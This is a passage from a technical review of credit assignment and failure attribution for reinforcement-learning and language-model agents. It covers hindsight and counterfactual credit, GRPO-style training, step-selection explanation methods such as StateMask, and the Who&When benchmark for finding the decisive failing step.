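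$$A^\pi(s_t,a) = r(s_t,a) - r^\pi(s_t) + \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{k\ge1}\gamma^k\left(\frac{h_k(a \mid s_t,s_{t+k})}{\pi(a \mid s_t)} - 1\right) r_{t+k}\right]$$

Here $r^\pi(s_t)$ is the average immediate reward, and $h_k$ is the hindsight probability for a situation reached $k$ steps later.

In the key-and-door run, the agent takes the key half the time overall but every time it succeeds. The ratio for taking the key is therefore $1/0.5 = 2$, and the credit in a successful run is $2 - 1 = 1$. Since 45% of runs succeed, this averages to the correct advantage, 0.45. For leaving the key, the ratio is 0 and the average is $-0.45$, which the agent can learn from successful runs alone, without ever leaving the key. A left turn at step 5 is as common in successful runs as it is overall, so it gets zero credit in every run. If the agent always glances at its hand when it holds a key, the glance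 also gets zero credit, because it is certain to happen in that situation whatever the outcome.

A second version conditions on the total return instead of a later situation, and averages over runs that begin with the action:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{a,\pi}\left[\left(1 - \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{h(a \mid s,G)}\right)G\right]$$

Both versions multiply by the reward, so every step of a failed run gets zero credit if failure scores 0. This doesn't harm training, because the agent learns from successful runs, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know why one run failed. Scoring success as 0 and failure as $-1$ fixes this. Agents left the key behind in 10 of every 11 failures, so leaving it gets a credit of $(1 - 0.5 \times 1.1) \times (-1) = -0.45$.

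### Where hindsight breaks down

The ratio is informative only if the later situation contains the right amount of information. Harutyunyan and colleagues built a task in which each of two actions usually led to its own situation but sometimes led to the other's. When they hid which situation the agent had reached, conditioning on situations stopped helping, but conditioning on returns still beat ordinary training. In another task, the first choice decided the final reward, and random rewards came in between. These made the total return so noisy that conditioning on it did about as well as ordinary training, while conditioning on situations was the most robust method.

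Too much detail in the later situation is also a problem. If it records everything the agent did, the hindsight probability of every action taken is 1. With two equally likely directions, a left turn at step 5 then gets a ratio of $1/0.5 = 2$ in each successful run, the same as taking the key. The error still averages out over many runs, but the method has lost its benefit. Language-model agents have this problem by default, because their situation is the transcript, which contains all their earlier actions.

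The agent also has to learn the hindsight probabilities, and small errors matter because the formulas divide by probabilities. *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) lists how to learn hindsight probabilities efficiently from limited data as an open question. The original tests used small tasks designed to expose particular weaknesses of older methods. One was a five-state chain with a shortcut that the agent rarely took, where hindsight credit estimated the shortcut's advantage more accurately than ordinary methods did from the same 1,000 runs.

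COCOA (counterfactual contribution analysis), which Meulemans and colleagues introduced in 2023, conditions on the rewarding event instead of the whole situation. According to Selvakumar, this reduces the spurious credit that the earlier method hands out. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) gives its credit as

$$w(s,a) = \frac{P^\pi(u \mid s,a)}{P^\pi(u \mid s)} - 1$$

where $u$ describes the event and is typically just the reward. For opening the door, taking the key gets $0.9/0.45 - 1 = +1$, leaving it gets $-1$, and the wandering steps get 0 however detailed the record of them is. If the agent also collects apples on the way, the apples change the total return but not the reward at the door, so they add no noise to the credit for the key.

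*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* also compares methods on five desirable properties. According to this comparison, COCOA gives zero credit to actions with no causal effect, but it can also give zero credit to actions that have one. For example, COCOA, like the advantage, gives no credit for picking up a key that the agent always takes. COCOA's credits also do not add up to the return.

### Comparing a run with others that had the same luck

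*Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of Alice, who plays football with children she has never met. She plays badly, but her teammate Megan is excellent and they win. An ordinary learning rule compares the win with the even chance Alice expected beforehand, and so reinforces her mistakes. But Alice now knows how good Megan is, so she can instead compare the result with what a team that included Megan would usually achieve. By that comparison the win is expected, and her own play gets little credit.

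Their method replaces the value $V(s_t)$ with a baseline that also uses information from later in the run, written $\Phi_t$:

$$\text{credit}_t = G_t - V(s_t,\Phi_t)$$

The information must be independent of the action, given the situation:

$$P(a_t \mid s_t,\Phi_t) = \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Megan's talent meets the condition because nothing Alice did caused it. Mesnard and colleagues prove that, under this condition, learning stays unbiased and the credit varies no more than ordinary credit does.

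In the sticking-lock example, suppose a light by the door shows in every run whether the lock is stuck. At step 2, the ordinary credit for taking the key is $1 - 0.45 = +0.55$ if the run succeeds and $0 - 0.45 = -0.45$ if the lock sticks. A baseline that takes the light into account is 0 when the lock is stuck and 0.5 when it works, so taking the key gets credit of 0 with a stuck lock and $+0.5$ with a working one. Both rules average 0.45 over all the runs in which the agent takes the key, but the second never gives this good decision negative credit for a stuck lock.

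If $\Phi_t$ also revealed whether the agent was holding the key at the door, the baseline would predict the outcome perfectly and taking the key would always get zero credit. Mesnard and colleagues compare this to learned helplessness, because an agent trained this way would treat everything as chance. To prevent this, they train one network to extract $\Phi_t$ from the run and another to guess the agent's action from $s_t$ and $\Phi_t$, and they penalise the first network whenever its output makes the guess easier.

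The penalty doesn't work perfectly. In a number-matching task with a noisy reward, heavy noise ruined ordinary training but hardly affected the new method. With almost no noise, the new method got worse, because some information about the action had leaked into $\Phi_t$ and the agent attributed effects of its own choices to chance. Performance collapsed when the penalty was weakened.

They also tested a version of key-to-door in which the value of the apples was set at random for each run, to either 1 or 10 points. Ordinary training needed about 3 billion steps before the agent opened the door 80% of the time, while counterfactual credit assignment learned the task quickly and consistently. When all apples were worth 1 point, both methods solved the task perfectly, but both versions of hindsight credit assignment struggled with the door and even with the apples. The researchers suggest this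 happened because the hindsight probabilities were learned imperfectly.

Counterfactual credit can differ from the skill terms in Pan and Schölkopf's split. Mesnard and colleagues note that, when one credits an action, the agent's own later actions count as chance. Suppose the original agent takes the key at step 2 and then turns it the wrong way. Its advantage at step 2 is $+0.45$, because taking the key improved its prospects at the time, averaged over what could happen next. A baseline that accounted for the later mistake would give that action zero credit, because this particular run would have failed with or without the key.

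### How language-model agents get their credit

The most common way to train language-model agents, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), makes neither comparison. It gives every token in run $i$ the same credit, the standardised final reward:

$$\hat{A}^{\,i} = \frac{R^i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R}$$

Here $\bar{R}$ and $\sigma_R$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards over a group of attempts at the same task. If 9 of 20 key-and-door runs succeed, each step of a success gets $+1.11$ and each step of a failure gets $-0.90$. A run that picks up the key but fails at the lock therefore discourages the agent from picking up the key. If all the runs succeed or all fail, every step gets zero credit and the agent learns nothing from them.

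GiGPO, introduced by Feng and colleagues in 2025, adds a comparison between runs that reach the same point. As Yin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Credit*, describe it, the algorithm groups turns that share an identical observation, standardises the results within each group, and adds the outcome to the credit for the whole run:

$$\hat{A}^{\,i}_t = \hat{A}^{\,i} + \omega\,\frac{R^i_t - \bar{R}_{\text{group}}}{\sigma_{\text{group}}}$$

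$R^i_t$ is the return from that turn on, and $\omega$ sets the weight of the adjustment. If the agent can see its key during the wandering steps, the method compares runs with the key only with each other, so the adjustment for turning left or right averages out around zero. If the corridor looks the same with and without the key, the method groups both kinds of run together and penalizes keyless agents for how they wander. Each adjustment still includes the effects of later luck, because it is computed from the final results of a few runs.

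HCAPO, a 2026 method, applies hindsight credit to language-model agents. The difficulty is estimating $h(a \mid s,y)$, the probability of an action given the state and the outcome. A long transcript almost never occurs twice, so we can't count how often successful runs took a given action at that point. Any such method has to use a model to estimate the probability, and different models may produce different estimates.

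Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, estimate the value at each turn without running the agent again. They work on search tasks with a known correct answer $y^*$. After each tool call, a frozen copy of the original model reads the transcript so far, and they measure the average log-probability $\bar{\ell}_k$ it assigns to the tokens of the correct answer. The remaining gap is $d_k = -\bar{\ell}_k + \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is a small constant, and the credit for the next turn is

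$$\delta_k = \log\frac{d_k}{d_{k+1}}$$

Closing the gap from 0.2 to 0.1 earns $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, while closing it from 5.1 to 5.0 earns only 0.02. The credits add up to the logarithm of the first gap over the last, so an agent gains nothing by padding its run with redundant searches. A search often returns only links, and the evidence appears when the agent opens one, so the full method shares credit with the turns just before. It adds the result to the GRPO credit:

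$$\hat{A}_k = \alpha_{\text{out}}\hat{A} + \alpha_{\text{turn}}\,r^{\text{turn}}_k$$

On BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of hard search questions over a fixed set of documents, training with TRACE raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score from 7.2 to 35.6 and a 30-billion-parameter model's from 8.4 to 42.6. These gains are over the untrained models, so they include whatever GRPO alone would have achieved.

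TRACE measures when the answer became predictable to one particular reader. It also credits an action and its result together, so its score doesn't separate skill from luck. A careless query that happens to return the decisive document gets as much credit as a well-chosen query that returns the same document from the same starting point.

Yin and colleagues let the agent nominate its own important turns. When its context fills up, the agent writes a summary that cites earlier turns, and the training algorithm multiplies the credit for each cited turn by a weight:

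$$\hat{A}^{\,i}_t = w^i_t\,\hat{A}^{\,i}$$

In a successful run, a cited turn normally gets a weight $\beta$ that strengthens its credit. The weight is larger if at least two successful runs and no failed runs cite a similar turn, but falls back to 1 if failed runs cite it too. In a failed run, the weight can exceed 1 only when at least two failed runs and no successful runs cite the turn.

On the same benchmark, Self-Credit improved Qwen3-8B by 37.0 points and Qwen3-32B by 36.2 over the untrained models. It beat the best of the other methods, which included GRPO and GiGPO, by 8.5 and 5.6 points, or about seven and five questions on the 83-question test set. The researchers also found that the cited turns tended to be related to the correct answer.

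Self-Credit has no negative weights, so it blames every turn in a failed run, even a good one such as picking up the key. The method also assumes that turns contribute independently, which is false when one turn picks up a key and a later turn uses it to open a lock. An agent that looks at its hand whenever it holds a key could cite that look when it succeeds, and training would then reinforce the look even though it didn't help open the lock.

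### What transcripts cannot settle

Zhang's survey covers 69 papers from January 2024 to July 2026, and 56 of them propose a new way to assign credit. Of these, 31 deal at least partly with agents, 21 with reasoning in a single response and 4 with several agents at once. Two researchers independently recorded which difficulties the methods in 42 of the papers try to address, and they agreed on 223 of 252 judgements. The most common difficulty, in 32 papers, was that nobody can directly check whether an intermediate step was right. Nineteen papers, including some of those 32, addressed the difficulty of returning to an earlier point in a run and replaying it exactly.

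The survey also gives a condition under which credit measures a causal effect. If researchers restore the same situation, including any hidden state, try both the actual action and an alternative, and continue both runs by the same rules, the average difference in return is an unbiased estimate of the action's effect under those rules. Changing the alternative or the rules changes the effect being measured.

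Without restoring the situation, it can be impossible to tell even whether a step's credit is positive or negative. Zhang proves this with an abstract example, which we restate with two keys. A hidden cue about the lock leads an agent to take a brass key in half its runs and a steel key in the other half, and the door always opens. In one world, the brass key fits every lock and the steel key fits only the locks for which the agent chose it. In the other world, the keys' roles are reversed. Choosing brass over steel raises the average success rate by 0.5 in the first world and lowers it by 0.5 in the second, but the transcripts in the two worlds are identical, so collecting more of them would not help.

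Zhang therefore classes learned value estimates, language-model judges and policy ratios as predictive proxies until someone has calibrated them against actual interventions or continuations. Most of the credit that language-model agents now learn from comes from these methods.

### Does credit that improves training find the right step?

Training can succeed even when the credit given to almost every individual step is wrong. GRPO gives negative credit to picking up a key in failed runs, but agents still learn to pick up keys because the positive credit from successful runs outweighs it. Someone reading a single failed run can't average out these errors across runs. A rise in benchmark scores is therefore weak evidence that a method identifies the right step. Testing that requires comparing the method's results with known answers.

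Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, make such a comparison with a score that they extract from training after the fact. Reinforcement learning usually starts from a reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and penalises the trained model for drifting away from it. At each point, the best policy $\pi^*$ maximises

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\left[Q^*(s,a) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}\right]$$

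where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. The solution makes an action more likely in proportion to $\exp(Q^*/\beta)$:

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\,e^{Q^*(s,a)/\beta}}{Z(s)}$$

Here $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms, and using the fact that the value under this objective is $V^*(s) = \beta\log Z(s)$, gives what the researchers call the progress advantage:

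$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$$

Anyone with both models can compute the left-hand side from a transcript, without labels or further runs. The result differs from the ordinary advantage because the value includes the penalty for drift. If the reference model picks up a key half the time and the trained model almost always does, the ordinary advantage of picking it up is close to zero. The progress advantage is close to $\beta\log 2$, or $0.69\beta$, so it can detect a habit that training has made automatic.

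The identity is exact only if training has reached the optimum, an assumption that Oh and colleagues describe as "barely falsifiable" for public models. At the optimum, training leaves irrelevant habits unchanged, but real training may also change habits such as an agent's phrasing or its preference for turning left, and the score would count those changes as progress.

The researchers applied the score to Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs in which experts had marked the decisive step. They predicted that the step with the lowest score was the decisive one. On the runs from a hand-built agent system, the score did nearly as well as AgenTracer, a model trained specifically to find failing steps. They call the task notably challenging even for AgenTracer. GPT-4o had generated these runs, while the scores came from pairs of smaller open models such as Gemma4-4B. The score therefore measured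 how training had changed a smaller model's tendency to write GPT-4o's words, which differs considerably from the advantage in the proof.

The same score also worked well for judging whole runs. Using it to pick the best of eight attempts at each task raised average success on four benchmarks from 33.1% for a typical attempt to 38.8% with Gemma4-4B, and from 54.7% to 62.1% with Qwen3.5-9B. The researchers acknowledge that these figures are optimistic, because they use whichever way of combining token scores worked best in each setting.

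In a more controlled test, they trained a small model on two puzzle games, so that they knew the true reference model, and used the score to select one run out of 128 for each starting position. In Sokoban, where moves always go as intended, the selected run succeeded for all 64 positions. In FrozenLake, where a move goes as intended only 80% of the time, the score did better than random selection but stayed far below the best possible result. Pan and Schölkopf's split explains the difference: without luck, the starting value and the agent's advantages determine the outcome, so a score that measures choices perfectly is enough to identify the successful runs, whereas in FrozenLake a run of good choices can still fail because of a slip.

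The same limit applies to finding a failing step. If the run failed because the lock stuck, none of the agent's choices had a negative advantage, but a rule that selects the lowest-scoring step will still mark one of them as the failing step.

Even a perfectly estimated advantage can disagree with the annotators when no luck is involved. Suppose a corridor has two keys, one after the other. The agent takes the first with probability 0.5 and, if it leaves that one, takes the second with probability 0.5. If having a key gives it a 0.9 chance of success at the door, its starting value is 0.675. Leaving the first key lowers this to 0.45, and leaving the second lowers it to 0. Leaving the second key therefore has the lowest advantage, $-0.45$, but the earliest correction that would have saved the run was to take the first.

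## Which moments do explanation methods for trained agents pick out?

Researchers usually explain an agent after training, when they have far more recorded behaviour than anyone will watch, so they need a rule for choosing which moments to examine. The first rules used the agent's own action values. Later methods train a second network to find the steps that the outcome depends on, and researchers check its choices by interfering with the agent at those steps.

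### How much was at stake

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, score each situation by the gap between the best and the worst action available in it:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q^\pi(s,a) - \min_a Q^\pi(s,a)$$

The HIGHLIGHTS algorithm selects the five situations with the largest gaps from 50 games played by the agent. It shows each as a 40-step clip, so viewers can see what led up to it. A variant compares each candidate with the most similar clip already in the summary, to avoid showing five near-identical escapes.

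Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, replace the worst action with the average one. A situation is critical if this difference exceeds a chosen threshold:

$$\max_a Q^\pi(s,a) - \bar{Q}(s)$$

Here $\bar{Q}(s)$ is the average value of all the available actions, each counted equally. To see what the two scores measure, suppose that the corridor in the key-and-door example has an open lift shaft at step 5. The agent can turn left, turn right or step into the shaft, which ends the run in failure. It has never stepped in. In a successful run, the scores are:

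| | Best minus worst | Best minus average | Advantage of the action taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 2, key within reach | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Step 5, beside the shaft | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Step 9, at the door with the key | 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

The gap measures how much the agent could have lost, whether or not that loss was likely. The shaft therefore scores as high as the key, even though the agent always walks past the shaft, which explains none of the difference between successes and failures. But the gap can also reveal a vital habit that advantage misses. If the agent always picked up the key, the gap there would still be 0.9.

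Averaging makes a single disastrous option count for less. If the agent could choose between 20 harmless directions and the shaft, best minus average would fall to about 0.04, while best minus worst would stay at 0.9. Amir and Amir acknowledge that their measure may make little sense when there are many actions, because an agent will never consider the worst one.

Both scores also depend on the agent's own estimates. An agent that never learned what keys are for would estimate nearly the same value for taking a key and leaving it, so step 2 would not appear in the summary. A viewer would want to find this kind of gap in an agent's knowledge.

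Huang and colleagues also give a definition that needs no action values. Under it, a situation is critical if the policy's entropy, a measure of how random its choice is, falls below a threshold. In the corridor, the door would count as critical but the key would not, because the agent takes the key half the time, which is as random as a choice between two actions can be. The definition makes more sense for the agents they trained, which earned a bonus for acting randomly wherever that lost them little reward. Even so, Huang and colleagues found action values more reliable.

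### What people learned from the clips

Amir and Amir tested their summaries on three agents that play Ms. Pac-Man. The agents had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games and averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points, respectively. Forty people watched summaries of two agents at a time, with the score hidden, and earned a bonus for choosing the better player. Their odds of choosing correctly were 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with clips from the start of play, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips.

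In the first experiment, HIGHLIGHTS had a statistically significant advantage over random clips only when people compared the 400-game and 2,000-game agents. In a second experiment with 48 people, the advantage was significant for all three pairs, and the more varied summaries helped further with the hardest pair. But people were poor judges of how much they had learned. In the first experiment, they compared the 400-game and 2,000-game agents more accurately with HIGHLIGHTS but were no more confident.

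Huang and colleagues asked 60 people whether they would take control of a simulated car in particular traffic situations. The better of two driving policies crashed once every 700 time steps and the other once every 640. People who had seen critical states took control significantly more often from the worse policy, but people who had watched a one-minute drive or random states did not. Those who had seen critical states also rated the better policy as more trustworthy, though that difference was not significant.

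In an earlier study with 72 people, the same researchers built sets of critical states for the video game Pong, some with deliberate errors. Trust fell sharply when a set showed the agent making a wrong move, but not when it left out a situation the agent should have treated as critical. The omission may have made people slightly more willing to take control. People seem to notice a wrong move much more readily than an omitted situation.

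### Steps that predict the result

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *EDGE*, drop the requirement for action values. Their method, EDGE, needs only recorded situations, actions and final rewards. A recurrent network reads a run and describes each step. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives similar inputs similar outputs, then turns each description into a number $f_t$, taking account of similar steps and similar runs. The last layer predicts the final reward $y$ as a weighted sum:

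$$\hat{y} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t f_t$$

The weight $w_t$ is the importance of step $t$. For games that end in a win or a loss, the model learns one set of weights for each result, and those weights depend on the step's position rather than on what happened there. The basic version therefore picks out the same positions in every win. This is close to a content-blind rule, which selects a step by its position without using the run's content, although EDGE needs the content of many runs to learn which positions to select.

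Guo and colleagues used this version in their main tests. It can work in games that start similarly and unfold at a similar pace, but it would fail in a corridor where the key's location changed from run to run. To explain individual runs, they either add steps that are similar to the important ones under the Gaussian process or use a small network to set the weights for each run.

*Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos* (2023) applies the same idea to video. Its method, Deep State Identifier, learns to predict the return from a recording of a run, then masks parts of the recording to find the states the prediction depends on. It works without labels for the important states.

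As with return decomposition, a step that helps a network predict the result need not have caused it. In one lost game of Pong, EDGE gave the most weight to the last few steps, when the agent missed the ball. Guo and colleagues infer that the agent lost because it was out of position. If so, the mistake came earlier and became visible only in the highlighted steps. Masking a video has the same weakness, because it changes the predictor's input but not the agent's behaviour.

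### Steps where a random action would do

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, interfere with the agent itself. They leave its policy fixed and train a second network, the mask, which looks at each situation and outputs 0 or 1. After a 0, the agent acts as usual. After a 1, a different action, chosen at random, replaces the agent's own. The mask learns to minimise the change in average total reward:

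$$\min_\theta \left|\eta(\pi_\theta) - \eta(\bar{\pi})\right|$$

Here $\bar{\pi}$ is the original agent, $\pi_\theta$ is the agent with the mask applied, and $\eta$ is the expected total reward. The more likely the mask is to leave the agent's action unchanged, the more important the step.

A mask that never intervened would satisfy this objective perfectly, so the researchers require it to randomise at least a certain share of actions. In practice, they add a bonus for randomising, but set its weight to zero in five of their ten games. Applying the mask changed the average reward by about 5% across the ten games, and by 15% in the worst case, the card game DouDizhu.

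The selected steps often make sense. In Pong, the mask protects the moments when the ball approaches the agent's paddle. In one match of the strategy game StarCraft II, it protects the opening moves, which build the army, and marks the final attack as unimportant, because by then the army would win without further orders. A prediction-based method could easily favour the final attack, where the win is most obvious.

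Because the objective depends only on the average total, effects can cancel out. If randomising one action would gain ten points and randomising another would lose ten, the mask could randomise both and leave the total unchanged. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss such pairs.

In games with several players, StateMask explains one agent at a time and treats the others as part of the environment. *MAGIC-MASK* (2025) extends the approach to groups of agents, which share information about masked situations. It is also meant to use less computation and to explore more of the situations that agents can reach.

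### Testing a choice by randomising it

Guo and colleagues introduced the standard test of whether selected steps matter. They take the top-ranked steps of a recorded run and find the longest unbroken stretch among them. They replay the run up to that stretch, make the agent act randomly until it ends, and then let the agent finish the game. Cheng and colleagues score the result as

$$\text{fidelity} = \log\frac{|d|}{d_{\max}} - \log\frac{l}{L}$$

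where $d$ is the change in reward, $d_{\max}$ the largest possible change, $l$ the length of the stretch and $L$ the length of the run. A high score means that a short stretch made a large difference. (Guo and colleagues used the opposite sign, so in their results lower is better.)

In a successful run through the original corridor, choosing at random at step 2 would cut the chance of success from 1 to 0.45. Averaging the change in reward before taking the logarithm gives this step a score of $\log 5.5 \approx 1.7$. A random turn at step 9 would cut the chance to 0.5, giving a score of about 1.6. Randomising a wandering step would still cut the chance to 0.9, because the agent would have to turn the key again and might get it wrong, but the score would be 0. If a method correctly named both step 2 and step 9, the test would check only one of them, because they are not next to each other.

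EDGE had the best fidelity in all three of the games in its main evaluation, against methods that included RUDDER and several ways of explaining a recurrent network. StateMask then beat EDGE in all ten of its games, whether the researchers used the top 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of steps. They also randomised 10% of each agent's actions, guided by each method, and measured the change in its win rate. These are the changes in percentage points for six of the games:

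| Game | EDGE | Value | Lazy gap | StateMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −63.0 | −0.4 | −36.2 | −84.9 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | −2.6 | −14.8 | −28.9 | −35.9 |
| Connect 4 | −33.3 | −26.3 | −22.6 | −35.4 |
| DouDizhu | −0.3 | −18.6 | −25.2 | −29.9 |
| StarCraft II | −70.0 | −77.3 | −72.0 | −83.0 |
| Breakthrough | −6.5 | −18.0 | −18.9 | −88.7 |

StateMask caused the largest drop in every row, by a very large margin in the board game Breakthrough. In StarCraft II and Connect 4, the margin is small compared with the variation between repeated experiments. The choice of steps also matters less as more actions are randomised. When 30% were randomised, the StarCraft II agent lost 97 points with all four methods.

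The "value" column shows results for a method that ranks situations by $V$, the expected return. Cheng and colleagues cite HIGHLIGHTS and critical states as its source, but both use gaps between action values. $V$ can be high when the game is already won and nothing the agent does matters. The lazy gap, the best action value minus the average, represents the older methods more fairly, and it did much better in Pong.

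Results also vary with the set-up. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, one simulated humanoid robot tries to run past another. When Guo and colleagues attacked the runner at the 30 positions that EDGE most often marked in its wins, its win rate fell by 35 points. In the StateMask experiments, an EDGE-guided attack on 10% of the runner's actions lowered its win rate by less than 3 points.

StateMask also has a built-in advantage in the fidelity test and the attacks, because both measure how much random actions reduce the reward, and its mask learns where this happens. The good scores show that the mask learned its task, but they are weaker evidence that it found the steps where the agent's decisions shaped the result.

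### Why random actions can overstate a step

In a follow-up, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RICE*, state that the mask approximates the value of the action the agent took minus the average, $\bar{Q}(s)$. If the agent took its best action, this is the same quantity that Huang and colleagues use to define critical states. We can split it into two parts:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) - \bar{Q}(s) = A^\pi(s,a) + \left[V^\pi(s) - \bar{Q}(s)\right]$$

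The first part is the advantage, and the second is how much the agent's usual behaviour beats random behaviour. The second part is the same for every action in that situation, so it can't be used to judge the particular choice the agent made. The RICE paper assumes that random actions are never better on average than the agent's own. Under that assumption, the second part never lowers a step's score.

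At the door, turning the key the right way has an advantage of 0.10, but it scores 0.50 when compared with a random turn. The extra 0.40 is how much better the agent's usual turn does than a random one. At step 2, the agent already chooses at random, so both methods give 0.45. Random replacement therefore ranks the door above step 2, while advantage ranks it far below.

The shaft gets a score of 0.30 although the agent never steps into it. StateMask's replacement rule raises the score because the random action must differ from the agent's own. If the agent turns left at step 5, the replacement is either a right turn or a step into the shaft, so the average loss is 0.45. Resampling the action from the agent's own policy would never lead into the shaft.

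Randomising several steps in a row makes the problem worse, because the early random actions can put the agent in situations it never reaches on its own. If the shaft ran alongside the corridor from step 3 to step 8, six random choices would drop the agent into it about 91% of the time. A running robot that moves its joints at random for long enough will probably fall over, whichever part of the run the researcher randomises.

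Measuring what happens if the agent acts at random is still the right test for an engineer who wants to know when a faulty motor would be most dangerous. But finding which decision turned a typical run into a success requires comparing it with the other decisions the agent might plausibly have made.

### Repairing the agent at the chosen steps

Guo and colleagues also tried to repair agents. They replayed each lost game up to ten times with random actions at the important steps, recorded any actions that led to a win, and had the agent use them whenever it met the same situation. Win rates rose by 1.2 to 2.9 points across the three games. Cheng and colleagues instead continued the agent's training from the steps that StateMask selected, which raised win rates by 0.5 to 2.4 points in the four games of their main comparison.

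RICE builds on this second approach. It starts some training runs from the most important step of a recorded run and others from the usual starting point, and it rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar situations. It also simplifies the mask's training. If random actions can't help on average, the mask can maximise reward plus a small bonus for every action it randomises, instead of minimising an absolute difference. This simplification cut training time by about 17%, with similar fidelity.

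The RICE experiments included a comparison that the attacks on agents lacked: they applied the same training procedure to steps chosen at random. The figures are final rewards, where higher is better:

| Task | Before | Random steps | Steps chosen by the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 3,559 | 3,649 | 3,664 |
| HalfCheetah (running robot) | 2,024 | 2,132 | 2,139 |
| Cryptocurrency mining | 14.4 | 15.1 | 16.6 |
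| Network defence | −23.6 | −25.9 | −20.0 |
| Driving | 10.3 | 11.7 | 17.0 |
| Evading malware detection | 42.2 | 48.6 | 57.5 |

Choosing steps at random gave 86% to 94% of the improvement in the four robot tasks, so the choice of step added little there. It mattered more in the other tasks. In driving, random steps gave only about a fifth of the improvement, and in network defence they made the agent worse. These results are the best evidence in this group that an explanation method's choice of steps, not just extra training, helped improve an agent.

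Restarting only from the important steps was less reliable. Under the earlier StateMask procedure, the driving agent's reward fell from 10.3 to 7.6, which the researchers attribute to overfitting. They also point out that the agent may already handle an important step perfectly, in which case more practice on it helps little. A method that finds where mistakes would badly affect the outcome therefore still has to be combined with one that finds where the agent makes them.

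### From a highlighted step to an explanation

People usually supply their own reasons for highlighted steps. Cheng and colleagues showed 41 people videos with steps highlighted by four different methods and asked which best matched their intuition. For a strong agent, 71% chose StateMask, and 59% did for a weaker one. These percentages measure how plausible the highlights looked, which doesn't establish that they were correct.

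Saliency maps mark the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed how researchers use these maps to explain game-playing agents and found that the explanations were often subjective and impossible to disprove. They then turned such explanations into hypotheses about Atari games and tested the hypotheses with counterfactuals, using three types of map. They concluded that saliency maps are better for exploring an agent's behaviour than for explaining it.

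The objection applies only partly to time steps. A saliency map usually concerns why the agent chose an action, while the methods here concern how a step affected the final reward. Researchers can test a step's effect directly by changing what the agent does at that step. The fidelity tests do this, so they could disprove a claim that some stretch of a run mattered.

But the fidelity tests do not check a person's interpretation of why the agent took the step. Guo and colleagues write that their Pong agent won one game because it bounced a difficult ball into a corner the opponent could hardly reach. Randomising the agent's actions could confirm that the shot mattered, but not that the agent was aiming for the corner. To test that, a researcher could move the opponent into the corner beforehand and see whether the agent aimed elsewhere.

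Guo and colleagues did test one explanation in this way. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, an opponent had learned to win by falling down, which made the runner fall too. EDGE gave these moments high weights in a game that the runner lost and lower weights in one that it won. The researchers guessed that the sight of the opponent was distracting the runner. When they hid the opponent from it at those moments, the runner's win rate rose by 35 points. Hiding the opponent at moments chosen by RUDDER raised the win rate by only 9 points, so the gain depended partly on which moments were chosen.

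## Can a language model find the failing step by reading the transcript?

A language-model agent's transcript is mostly text, so another language model can read it and name the step that went wrong. Researchers call a model used this way a judge. In the simplest version, nobody has to train the judge, look inside the agent or run the agent again.

Much of this research concerns multi-agent systems, in which language-model agents with different roles, such as planning or browsing the web, take turns. In 2025, Cemri and colleagues published MAST, a taxonomy that sorts the failures of these systems into 14 kinds. *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that these range from disobeying the task to acting against the agent's own reasoning. According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, MAST covers more than 1,600 runs and shows that poor coordination and system design do as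 much harm as errors by individual models. Designers can use a taxonomy to see which kinds of failure are common, but an engineer with one failed run also needs to know where it went wrong.

### The decisive step as a benchmark task

Zhang and colleagues turned the search for that step into a task with a right answer when they released the Who&When dataset in 2025. By the definition discussed earlier, a mistake is decisive if correcting it, and whatever goes wrong afterwards, would have made the run succeed. For a mistake by agent $i$ at step $t$, with $\tau^{(i,t)}$ as the corrected run and $Z$ equal to 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, this means

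$$\Delta_{i,t}(\tau) = 1 \iff Z(\tau) = 1 \ \text{ and } \ Z(\tau^{(i,t)}) = 0$$

The judge has to find the earliest decisive mistake:

$$(i^*,t^*) = \arg\min_{(i,t):\,\Delta_{i,t}(\tau)=1} t$$

Read literally, this definition can select a harmless mistake. Suppose the agent in the key-and-door corridor misreads a sign at step 1, which changes nothing, and then leaves the key behind at step 2. If we correct the misreading and everything after it, the run succeeds, so the misreading counts as the earliest decisive mistake. The experts who labelled Who&When instead looked for the most severe mistakes, those that could directly make the run fail.

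Of the 184 failed runs, 126 come from teams of agents that the CaptainAgent algorithm assembled separately for each question. These runs have at most ten steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-crafted system of five agents, and average 52 steps, with a maximum of 130. The questions come from GAIA and AssistantBench, two benchmarks of realistic tasks such as looking up and combining facts from the web.

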